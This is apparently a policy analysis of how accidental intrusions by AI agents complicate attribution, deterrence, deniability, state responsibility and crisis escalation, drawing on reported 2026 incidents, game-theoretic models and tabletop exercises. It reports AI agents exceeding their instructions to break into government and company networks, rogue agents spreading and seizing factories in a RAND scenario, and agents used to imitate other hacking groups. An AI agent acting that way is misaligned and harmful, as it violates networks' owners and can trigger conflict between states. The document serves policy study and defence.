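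OpenAI is a private company, and Australians are used to treating American companies as separate from the American government. But a state that directs its own technology companies may assume that its rival does the same. AISI is part of the British government, so if its agent had gone into a Russian ministry instead of a public software project, Britain could not have blamed a private company.

Two other reasons might still apply between rivals. The first is that the agents took little of value. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held only aggregated statistics. But this depended on where the agents happened to go, and another agent might get into the network of a hospital or a power company.

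The second is that OpenAI's agents were indiscriminate. They attacked Hugging Face, an American company, and Smalley and Greig report that they also tried to breach the website of the US Department of Education. No American policy towards Australia would explain attacks on American targets. A rival could reason the same way, but only if it learned of the accidents in the United States. Anthropic's October report helps by documenting that an American company's agents intruded on American government sites.

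Timing also helped, because Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion 12 weeks after it happened, when the two countries had no dispute that it could worsen. A government that catches an intruder during a border crisis may have only hours to decide what the intrusion means.

### How likely an intrusion is to be deliberate

A state that can't tell whether an intrusion was accidental or deliberate has to judge by how common each kind is. Suppose it detects intrusions from its rival each year, of which *d* are deliberate and *a* are accidental. If it knows nothing else about an intrusion, the chance that it was deliberate is *d*/(*d* + *a*).

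The state then chooses whether to retaliate or ignore the intrusion. It loses 30 if it retaliates for an accident, because it starts a quarrel over nothing, and 10 if it ignores a deliberate intrusion, because the rival gets away with it. It loses nothing if it chooses correctly. If p is the chance that the intrusion was deliberate, the average loss is 30(1 − p) from retaliating and 10p from ignoring. These are equal when p is 75%, so the state should retaliate only when p is higher than that.

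| Deliberate intrusions a year | Accidents a year | Chance that one is deliberate | Yearly cost of always retaliating | Yearly cost of always ignoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 3 | 20 | Retaliate |
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 180 | 20 | Ignore |
| 20 | 6 | 77% | 180 | 200 | Retaliate |

The first row resembles the world before agents, when people carried out nearly every intrusion. The state could treat each one as deliberate and be wrong about once in ten years. In the second row, accidents are common, and the state does better by ignoring every intrusion, including the two real attacks.

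In the third row, agents also make deliberate intrusions ten times as frequent. The chance that any given intrusion is deliberate rises back above the threshold, so the state retaliates again. Although it acts sensibly on what it knows, 6 of its 26 responses a year are now mistakenly aimed at accidents, 60 times as many as in the first row.

Retaliating is only slightly better in that row, with a loss of 180 rather than 200. If the state could tell every accident from every attack, it would avoid the whole 180, which is the main attraction of notification schemes.

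The threshold depends on the ratio between the harm of retaliating by mistake and the harm of ignoring a deliberate intrusion. If retaliation might start a war, and this raises the harm of a mistake to 90, the threshold rises to 90% and the state ignores all 20 deliberate intrusions in the third row. In a crisis, an intrusion may be the first step of an attack. If that raises the harm of ignoring it to 30 while the harm of a mistake stays at 30, the threshold falls to 50%, and 7 deliberate intrusions alongside 6 accidents are enough for the state to retaliate every time. So in a crisis, a state may retaliate for an accident that it would have ignored in a quiet year.

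### What else the victim knows

A real victim also knows what the intruder reached. In the third row, suppose half of the accidents but only 1 in 20 of the deliberate intrusions reach health statistics. Health statistics would then see 3 accidents and 1 deliberate intrusion a year, so an intrusion found there has only a 25% chance of being deliberate, and the state should let it go.

Suppose the reverse holds for military networks, so that half of the deliberate intrusions reach them but only 1 in 20 of the accidental ones do. There is then a 97% chance that an intruder found there is deliberate. The state will almost certainly retaliate, and about once every three years the intruder will be an agent that nobody sent.

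Allies would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose Australia expected one deliberate hostile intrusion by the United States every ten years and six accidental ones a year. With no other information about an intrusion, it would put the chance that it was deliberate at under 2%. Finding the intruder in a military network would raise that to only 14%. Australia's calm response to the Medicare intrusion is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would respond.

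The calculation counts only intrusions that the victim detects, and these may not be a representative sample. Suppose there are 20 deliberate intrusions and 6 accidental ones, and that the accidents are easier to notice because the agent isn't trying to hide. If the victim detects 90% of the accidents and 30% of the deliberate intrusions, the chance that a detected intrusion is deliberate falls from 77% to 53%. If the detection rates are reversed, it rises to 91%. The incidents of 2026 don't show which case is more realistic, because Hugging Face noticed its intruder but the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not.

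Accidents may also come in bursts, because one cause can produce many intrusions. OpenAI's agents apparently accessed five Australian government sites in June because the same company was running similar agents on similar questions. The victim has no easy way of seeing that such intrusions share a cause. An analyst who assumed that accidents happened independently, at a steady rate of 6 a year, would expect five or more in a single month only about once in 6,000 months, and might therefore rule out accident.

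Nobody yet knows the real numbers for a pair of rivals. Anthropic's review found about one incident for every 47,000 test runs. At that rate, a developer that ran ten times as many tests as Anthropic would cause about 30 incidents. Those were hacking tests, so the rate for ordinary work could be very different. Developers have also tightened their controls since then. OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and that its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity.

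### How accidents protect deliberate attacks

In the model so far, the number of deliberate attacks is fixed, but a rival can adjust it. With a threshold of 75%, the state retaliates only when deliberate intrusions outnumber accidents by more than three to one. If there are 6 accidents a year, the rival can carry out up to 18 deliberate intrusions a year without provoking retaliation or having to lie about any of them.

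A government that benefits from this cover has less reason to make its companies careful. It has more reason if the other side has already started retaliating, because it then suffers for accidents it did not want. The targeted state might also do better to retaliate occasionally below the threshold, even though some of those responses would punish accidents, because a rival that expects no response will keep adding attacks until it gets one.

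## Deniability when an agent carries out the act

A government accused of hacking can deny involvement, as states always have. If an AI agent carried out the intrusion, the government can instead admit that the agent belonged to it or to one of its companies, but say that nobody ordered the intrusion. This excuse is newer, because a team of people doesn't break into a foreign ministry by accident.

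Deniability is a state's ability to disown an act without anyone conclusively proving it wrong. A state whose AI agent breaks into a network can deny involvement or say the intrusion was an accident. To rebut a denial of involvement, the victim has to find out who carried out the intrusion. If the state calls it an accident, the victim has to find out what people on the other side intended, and the traces on its own servers seldom show that.

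### How investigators work out who did it

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by Chen, Coco and other Chinese and European lawyers, divides attribution into three kinds. Technical attribution uses forensic evidence to identify an operation's origin, methods and servers. Political attribution is a government's declaration of who was responsible, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution treats the act as a state's own under international law. A government can publicly blame a rival on the basis of a political judgement, but it needs legal attribution before it can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that the law allows in response to another state's wrongdoing.

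The technical side of attribution consists mostly of comparing an intrusion's traces with those of earlier ones. This works because hacking groups reuse servers and code, keep regular working hours and return to the same kinds of target. No single clue is conclusive, but many together can be. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls the process tedious but says that states have become better at it and have attributed much of the significant activity.

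Attackers have long planted false clues. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes several cases. In one, American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. A human team that poses as another group has to suppress its own habits for weeks, and one slip can expose it. An agent has no native language or office hours to hide, and its operators could give it published reports on another group's methods and tell it to imitate them.

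Agents may also confuse investigators without anyone intending it. Two unrelated groups that use the same AI model may leave similar code, so a resemblance between two intrusions is weaker evidence that one group carried out both. Csernatoni and Pawlak say that attribution methods designed for human attackers still work but are becoming more vulnerable to false signals that machines generate. The worry is reasonable, but none of the agent attacks described earlier involved a proven imitation of another group.

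An agent can copy a group's code, but some evidence is harder to fake, such as who benefits from the theft. If an intruder takes a country's negotiating papers a week before a summit, few governments would have had a reason to want them. Somebody also chose the target, paid for the computing and read the results, and an informant or an intercepted message may reveal who it was.

Motive and timing can point to the wrong state. In 1998 the United States found intruders in its military networks while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

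Human sources can correct such mistakes, but a government that reveals what an informant said may lose the informant. A government may therefore know who attacked it and still be unable to prove this to its allies.

### What happens when blame becomes less likely

In Case 4 of the signaling model, an intrusion used only 0.5 in resources but carried a 50% chance of a punishment of 10. That risk deterred unresolved challengers, who valued the disputed island at 4.

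The table shows what happens when only the chance of punishment changes. As before, the numbers are illustrative, and the target knows who broke in even when it can't prove it.

| Chance of punishment | Expected cost | Who breaks in | How often the target then concedes | Resolved challenger's average gain | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5 | Nobody | No intrusion to respond to | 0 | 30% |
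| 50% | 5.5 | Resolved only | Always | 4.5 | 0% |
| 35% | 4 | Resolved only (a bluffer would just break even) | Always | 6 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.5 | Resolved always, unresolved 3 times in 7 | 37.5% | 2.25 | 19% |
| 0% | 0.5 | Resolved always, unresolved 3 times in 7 | 12.5% | 0.75 | 26% |

If agents reduce the chance of punishment from 50% to 10%, the expected cost of the act falls from 5.5 to 1.5. An unresolved challenger now gains 2.5 from a successful bluff so, as in Case 2, the act no longer separates resolved and unresolved challengers.

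The punishment would have to rise from 10 to 35 to stop the bluffing at a 10% chance of punishment. In practice it would probably fall. Baliga and colleagues point out that a defender who is unsure of the culprit prefers a milder response, because it does less harm if the defender blames the wrong party. If doubt cut the punishment from 10 to 5, the expected cost would be 1, the same as in Case 2.

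### How one attacker's aggression shields the others

Unlike the discussion so far, the model by Baliga and colleagues does not assume that the target knows who attacked it. The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to strike. An attacker with that opportunity compares what it would gain with the harm it would suffer from retaliation. The defender then sees a signal, which is all the available evidence, such as the systems attacked, the location of the servers and the style of the code.

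This evidence can lead the defender to see an attack that never happened (a false alarm), miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. Retaliation makes up for part of the damage if its target is guilty but does harm if the target is innocent. If that harm is 1 and the benefit of retaliating is *y*, the defender should retaliate against a state only when the chance that it is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. With a benefit of 0.25, the threshold is 75%.

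A simplified example shows why the attackers affect one another. Suppose two rivals, X and Y, each carry out 10 intrusions a year. Nine of Y's intrusions and one of X's look like Y's work. An intrusion that looks like Y's therefore has a 90% chance of being Y's, so the defender retaliates against Y.

Now suppose X starts using agents and carries out 50 intrusions a year, of which 5 look like Y's work. The chance that Y was behind an intrusion that looks like its work falls to 64%, because only 9 of the 14 such intrusions are Y's. The defender no longer retaliates against Y, although Y has changed nothing. Y can increase its intrusions to 16 a year without the defender becoming sure enough to punish it.

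In the full model, every attacker adjusts to the others. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they generally attack more. A state that focuses on deterring one or two main rivals may therefore fail even against them, because aggression by anyone else makes those rivals less suspect.

Imitation gives similar protection. If X still carried out only 10 intrusions but made 4 of them look like Y's, there would be a 69% chance that Y was behind any intrusion that looked like its work, again too low for retaliation. The model implies that attackers will imitate states that are already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender readily believes evidence against them. Those states can then claim, sometimes correctly, that somebody framed them.

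Accidents by AI agents resemble false alarms in the model by Baliga and colleagues, since no state chose to attack. In that model, reducing false alarms never encourages attacks and usually discourages them. By the same reasoning, more accidents would weaken deterrence against every rival, including those whose companies have never had one. The comparison is imperfect because retaliating for an accident can still do some good.

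Better evidence about who carried out an attack doesn't always strengthen deterrence, so spending more on attribution won't necessarily restore the deterrence that agents weaken. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack comes from North Korean servers without that code, American officials may doubt that North Korea was responsible, and North Korea can take advantage of the doubt. In a numerical example of this kind, Baliga and colleagues find that the attacker strikes 33% of the time with the better evidence, compared with 25% without it.

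### The accident excuse

Real accidents make it plausible that nobody ordered a given intrusion. In the earlier example, with 6 accidents a year, a rival could order up to 18 intrusions a year before punishment became worthwhile. With one accident every ten years, it could order only about one intrusion every three years.

A rival state that ordered an intrusion would call it an accident as readily as one that didn't, so the excuse itself tells the victim little about intent. The rival is protected mainly because the victim knows that real accidents are common. When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose such accidents, they can therefore make false excuses more believable, even from governments that have nothing to do with either company.

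Deniability also depends on where accidents happen. In the same example, 3 accidental intrusions a year reached health statistics and 0.3 reached military networks. A rival could therefore pass off 9 deliberate intrusions a year into health statistics as accidents, but fewer than one into military networks. Claiming an accident is a far better cover for spying on ordinary government offices than for preparing for war.

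A government that calls an agent's act an accident admits that the agent came from its own country, so this excuse doesn't fit well with a denial of involvement. If the government first denies involvement and then claims an accident after investigators have traced the agent, it will have trouble persuading anyone.

A government also weakens the excuse when it hires private companies to hack for it. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a US presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 that creates a programme for private companies to run cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control. The memorandum doesn't exclude AI agents. If intelligence agencies can't clearly show a group's connection to a foreign government, the companies may treat it as a legitimate target.

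Suppose another country then finds an American company's agent in one of its networks. The agent may have got there by accident, or the company may have sent it after criminals with the US government's approval. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that contractors could be among the first to use offensive agents, which would make it harder to tell commercial experiments from operations that a state can disown. A rival would have less reason to believe that an intrusion was a company's mistake, even though the US government would have more ways to explain it.

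### Whose act it is in law

In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for wrongful acts. Courts and governments widely accept the articles' rules on attribution as binding custom. Brazil, for example, said in a 2021 statement that these rules also cover states' use of information technology. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, has published the statement.

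Under these rules, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence agencies. This holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission.

If an intelligence agency's AI agent went further than its operators intended, the same reasoning would probably make the state responsible even if nobody had ordered the intrusion, because the operators launched the agent as part of their official work. The same applies to a company when it is using a legal power to carry out government functions.

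A state is responsible for the acts of other private companies only if they follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, when it considered American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because there was not enough evidence that the United States controlled the operations in which they took place.

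No public information suggests that the US government directed OpenAI's intrusions in Australia, so under these rules they were not American acts. A company working in the new American programme would be a harder case, especially if its agent went beyond an operation officials had approved.

Lawyers disagree about how much agents unsettle these rules. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, published in Balsillie Papers, argues that sovereignty, attribution and the duty to prevent harm all depend on identifiable human intent, which may be missing when an agent acts. Chen and colleagues warn that AI can obscure the human involvement on which state responsibility has traditionally depended. But a state can be responsible for something its government never intended, as their example of the disobedient officer shows. The practical difficulty is more often showing who was running the agent.

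Legal and technical experts at a November 2025 workshop also disagreed, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Some thought AI changed cyber operations in degree but not in kind, while others warned that the technology was moving too fast for settled conclusions. The workshop report concluded that existing law still applies.

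Intent may matter more when an agent causes serious damage. Buchan (2026) asks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* whether a state breaks the UN Charter's ban on force if its AI system does harm that nobody intended. In one of his examples, a drone near a border mistakenly attacks someone in a third country. Lawyers have seldom had to consider this question, because a state that fires a conventional weapon usually means to.

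The intrusions in Australia, in which agents mostly read files, were far below the level of force. But Buchan notes that a growing number of governments think a cyber operation can amount to force without causing physical damage if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack.

A state may also find it harder to claim it could not have predicted the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) observes that AI tools can model how damage would spread through electricity, water and telecommunications systems. A military that has such tools has less excuse for not foreseeing the damage.

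A state may have failed in a duty of its own even when a private company's accident is not the state's act. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory to violate other states' rights.

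Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Where it applies, it requires reasonable efforts rather than perfect results, and it depends partly on what the state knew. After the disclosures of 2026, a government with leading AI companies can hardly say it didn't know agents could break into foreign networks.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It points out that international human rights law places duties on states and not directly on companies, so the law does little to restrain AI companies unless governments regulate them.

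Legal responsibility therefore doesn't always match the evidence of intent. A state may owe compensation for an intrusion by its army's agent even if the intrusion reveals nothing about the state's plans. A government may also quietly welcome a private company's intrusion without being legally responsible for it. The victim would have no right to take countermeasures against that government unless the government had broken some other duty, such as the duty to prevent harm. A state that can blame a private company may avoid some punishment even when its rival is fairly sure of its motives.

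### When a state wants others to know

Complete deniability is useful to a spy but nearly useless to a state that wants to coerce a rival, because that state needs the rival to know who is threatening it. In the table above, the resolved challenger gains 6 when its chance of punishment is 35% but only 0.75 when that chance is zero. If the target didn't know who was responsible, it could learn nothing about the challenger's resolve from the intrusion.

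Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, use similar reasoning to explain why states claim some operations and deny others. Attackers nearly always have to hide while they prepare, but they make a political choice about whether to take credit afterwards. A state that wants its rival to fear future attacks has good reason to claim past ones, but it gains nothing by claiming a theft of information. China, for example, denied breaking into the US Office of Personnel Management.

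The attacker can claim responsibility privately, by telling only the victim or leaving a signature that the victim will recognise. Poznansky and Perkoski think this gives the victim a chance to concede without facing public pressure to retaliate. A public claim does more for the attacker's reputation but makes punishment more likely. If punishment is certain, the expected cost in the table is 10.5, which is more than the island is worth even to a resolved challenger.

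Blackmail is an exception because it can work without the attacker admitting who it is. In 2014, hackers who had already proved that they held Sony's private files demanded that the company cancel a film about killing North Korea's leader. The threat partly worked even though North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement.

Governments can also refuse to confirm or deny an operation. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) argues that this makes cyber operations considerably more useful than earlier researchers had recognised. The target can draw its own conclusions, but the attacker never makes a public admission that the target would have to respond to.

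A resolved state can therefore give up the deniability that agents provide. If it acknowledges an intrusion in a way that raises its chance of punishment from 10% to just over 35%, a bluffer would lose by doing the same. The acknowledgement then distinguishes resolved states from bluffers, even though the intrusion alone no longer does. Agents therefore do the most damage to signals that no one claims responsibility for, such as quiet probes.

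A claim of responsibility is useful only if the target believes it. Poznansky and Perkoski note that several terrorist groups often claim the same attack. If networks are full of unexplained intrusions by agents, a state could likewise take credit for an accidental intrusion or one that somebody else carried out. The victim would probably want details that only the real intruder could know.

### Deniability as a brake on escalation

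Deniability can help both sides avoid a larger conflict, as silence between rivals did in the covert wars Carson studied. When Russian agencies hacked the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 US election, they posed as a lone Romanian hacker. Perkoski told UConn Today (*Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*) that doubt about the culprit makes it hard for the United States to take a hard line, and that Russia avoids claiming credit partly to limit escalation.

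The accident excuse could work similarly. A government that catches a rival's agent and doesn't want a crisis can publicly accept the explanation even if it has private doubts. It might ask for an apology and better controls, which its voters would probably find easier to accept than silence about a deliberate attack. But this restraint also protects a rival that keeps attacking, and it depends on both governments wanting to avoid a conflict.

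Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine deniability in proxy wars, where great powers support opposing sides without openly fighting each other. No proxy war during the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to careful and sometimes barely successful crisis management rather than to low risk. Leaders could talk directly, had hours to decide, and understood each other's nuclear red lines. They also had only loose control over the groups they armed, so they could plausibly say that a proxy had acted alone.

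Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy conflicts will increase the risk of great-power war as AI advances. They list deniability as one factor that could limit the increase, but expect autonomous systems and faster decisions to erode deniability. They judge the direction of the change, not its size, and rely on historical cases and reasoning because there is little direct evidence.

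A patron may find it harder to deny responsibility for an attack by an AI agent than for one by a militia. A militia has its own leaders and grievances, so the patron can believably blame it. An AI agent has no independent cause to explain why it attacked an enemy's headquarters, and if the patron supplied the agent and keeps it running, the patron is an obvious suspect. But agents sometimes do exceed their instructions, which gives the patron an excuse that it didn't have with ordinary weapons.

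Australia accepted that kind of explanation from an ally's company when little was at stake, but no public case yet shows a rival state accepting one.

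## How governments respond when intent is unclear

When a government finds a hostile AI agent in its networks, officials have to work out what it has reached and decide how to respond, and they may have to do so before they know who sent it or whether anyone did. No government has publicly described making that decision about a rival's agent during a crisis. The closest evidence comes from exercises in which officials and analysts played cabinet members, and from the long record of states hacking each other without going to war.

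### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the most relevant exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation from players.

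| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, including every place in the fourth group. The third group consisted mostly of junior analysts, so its discussions are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

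In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on American self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

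All four groups discussed who the most likely culprit was, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

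If the US blamed China for something a rogue agent had done, it would lose the partner it most needed while the agent kept spreading. A wrong guess would therefore do more harm here than in the earlier calculation of when to retaliate, where a mistake only started a needless quarrel.

Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret responses:

- strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, including those for command and communications
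- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

These steps don't depend on who the culprit is, but a rival may still draw conclusions from them. A sudden effort to protect American military communications could look to China like preparation for an attack, even if the US was only worried about a rogue agent.

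Uncertainty about further attacks made players more aggressive. They said that if they couldn't rule out more attacks, they would favour stronger responses and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. They also wanted things the government did not have, including a quick way to trace an agent's owner, a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a back channel to China about rogue AI. In the second half of the game, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but if the data centre was in China, attacking the agent would also mean attacking China.

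Nobody played China, so the exercises can't show how Beijing would have interpreted the crisis. They also can't show how much each feature of the crisis mattered, because every group faced essentially the same attack with the same death toll. The findings are based on discussion notes and RAND analysts' judgement of which issues were decisive. Many of the players already worked on AI policy or had an interest in it, so they may have been quicker than an ordinary cabinet to suspect a rogue agent.

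RAND told the players who was responsible, which is perhaps the biggest simplification. After a real attack, officials might still be arguing a week later about who did it. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would help show how much that ability changes their decisions.

### When the attack is deadlier or the culprit clearer

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three mock cabinet meetings, each with a different attack, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks took part. At the end, the organisers asked them whether the United States was at war.

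| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Confidence about the culprit | Players who said the US was at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

In the Iran game, players immediately called for military strikes. They were more cautious about Russia and China, but three games are too few to show why. Iran was the weakest of the three suspects, and its attack was the deadliest and the easiest to attribute. The China game also included a blockade of Taiwan and the disruption of American military communications, and players seemed to think none of these acts alone would have amounted to war. Harding and her co-authors would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate the variables.

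The players did not ask what the attacker had intended. When the organisers raised the question, most players in all three games said intent didn't matter. One in the Iran game said, "We have to deal with results, so I care less about their intent." In the China game, the player acting as chief of staff inferred intent from the act, arguing that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows people will die.

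If real cabinets think this way, losing information about intent matters less after a mass killing than after a quiet intrusion. But players seem to have cared about intent more than they said. One inferred Russia's intent from its restraint, arguing that it had chosen a blackout because it wanted an aggressive option short of a world war. Some who said the US was not at war with Russia also had doubts about Russia's intent. And unlike RAND's players, these players did not have to consider whether the attacks were accidents.

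Players in the Russia and China games wanted a cyber response that would hurt the attacker without starting a war, but a cyber expert in the Russia game warned that preparing one would probably take weeks. AI agents might shorten the preparation, but investigators would then have less time to check that the government was punishing the right country. Some players also thought the American public would want a visible response, which weakens the idea that a quiet hack can calm a crisis.

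Players in the CSIS exercises acted more slowly because they were unsure who was responsible, while RAND's players became more aggressive because they were unsure about the next attack. A real government would probably have both doubts at once, and neither set of exercises shows which would affect its response more.

RAND later ran similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for when such attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of what its model could do.

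An exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. RAND's players had found these two explanations the hardest to reconcile.

### Why cyber conflict has mostly stayed contained

States have so far not gone to war over a cyberattack, despite many opportunities. The most expensive attack was NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine, crippled companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018. The US then imposed sanctions and later charged six Russian officers, but no country treated the attack as a reason for war.

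Several things made restraint easy. War with a nuclear power would have been far worse than the damage, which was mostly lost data and lost business. Much of the harm outside Ukraine looked like spillover. Governments also had about eight months between the attack and the public accusation to investigate and agree on what to do.

In a 2015 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brake warned that a growing number of cyberattacks, accidents and failures could set off an international crisis, and that ambiguity about responsibility and intent would make such a crisis harder to handle. The ambiguity was real, but NotPetya and the many intrusions since suggest that governments can tolerate a lot of it. They usually have time to investigate, ways to talk to each other, and strong reasons not to fight.

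This record is reassuring, but it comes mostly from operations that people planned and supervised. It is a weaker guide to what would happen if intrusions became much more frequent, or if governments had to respond in minutes. States also cannot always count on being able to talk. In 2024, for example, the Kremlin said that its crisis hotline with Washington was not in use.

### Three ways an attack could escalate

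The danger of an agent's attack depends largely on its target. An attack on civilian systems, such as banks or hospitals, is the least likely to lead to nuclear war. Agents could make such an attack more damaging, but the two governments would still have time to negotiate, impose sanctions or respond in kind.

An attack on critical infrastructure could do as much harm as bombing, for example by shutting down ports or a power grid. A state willing to do that deliberately has probably already prepared for war, so the attack is more likely to accompany a war than to cause one. Russia, for instance, disabled the Viasat satellite network as it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

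The 2026 war with Iran also fits this pattern. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on a CSIS report, lists 36 Iranian attacks on water systems in Minnesota alone. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* argues that if Iran is willing to strike Gulf states with weapons, hacking American and Israeli infrastructure is a less risky extension of the same campaign. According to SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, the cyber risk has been quieter than public discussion suggests, and the greatest strategic danger is access that attackers keep for later use.

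However, the argument that infrastructure attacks accompany wars holds only if somebody ordered the attacks. If a company's agent exceeded its instructions and shut down a foreign port, neither government would have prepared for war, but the port's government might assume the other had.

The third and most worrying possibility is an intrusion into military systems connected to nuclear weapons. Nuclear forces share satellites and communication networks with conventional ones, which strategists call entanglement. An attacker that only wants to disrupt conventional forces could accidentally disable part of a rival's nuclear command system. The rival might think a first strike was coming and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

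Entanglement is hard to judge from outside. American commanders have considered the cyber threat to their nuclear command systems fairly small, partly because much of the equipment is old and has few connections. But modernisation adds commercial software and links to other systems, and old equipment has not always been safe. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described a 1990s firewall weakness that could have let outsiders send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic.

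States with experienced hackers and good intelligence are more likely to know which systems to avoid. Smaller states and criminals know less, and agents give them the means to attack targets they don't understand. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* makes the point that nobody can test a cyberattack on a nuclear network without risking an accidental nuclear war. That risk should discourage a government from launching such an attack, but it won't stop an agent that enters the network by mistake.

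### How much time leaders have

A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States. Within that time, the president would have to learn of the launch, judge what it meant and decide whether to respond. Establishing that rogue agents were responsible took a week in RAND's scenario and, in the Hugging Face case, at least five days after the victim went public.

An intrusion is dangerous because it may change how leaders interpret the next warning, or make them fear that they won't be able to retaliate if they wait. Finding an intruder does not in itself impose a 25-minute deadline, because no missile is in the air.

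How much an intrusion should change leaders' view of a rival's intent depends on how common intrusions are when no strike is coming. Suppose that during a crisis, leaders put the chance that their rival is about to strike at 1% (the numbers here are illustrative). They expect to find an intruder in their command network 90% of the time if a strike is coming and 5% of the time if it isn't. Finding one should raise their estimate to about 15%. If stray agents and routine spying raised the 5% to 30%, finding an intruder should raise the estimate only to about 3%.

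Leaders should find each intrusion less alarming as intrusions become more common. The risk is greatest while agents are spreading and leaders still judge by the old rate, because they would think a strike was five times as likely as it was. They would also have to make this judgment more often. Once they had adjusted, they might make the opposite mistake and ignore an intrusion that did precede an attack.

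### When machines respond first

Erskine and Miller, introducing a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, identify two ways AI could affect such decisions. It could respond to an attack without waiting for a person (automated self-defence), or it could advise the people who decide (decision support).

In a 2025 essay, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described how automated cyberdefence could go wrong. If one state uses agents to attack networks and another uses them to defend its own, the attacking agents may learn that more aggressive methods get them into more systems, and the defending agents may learn that counterattacking works better than blocking. Without human oversight, each side's agents could keep provoking the other's. SIPRI compares this to the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the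 US stock market that temporarily wiped out about $1 trillion.

An accident could start such an exchange. For example, a company's agent in state A might stray into a ministry's network in state B. B's defensive agent might respond by disabling the server the intruder came from, which also runs services for a hospital. To officials in A, this would look like a deliberate attack on a hospital, even though nobody in either government had decided to attack.

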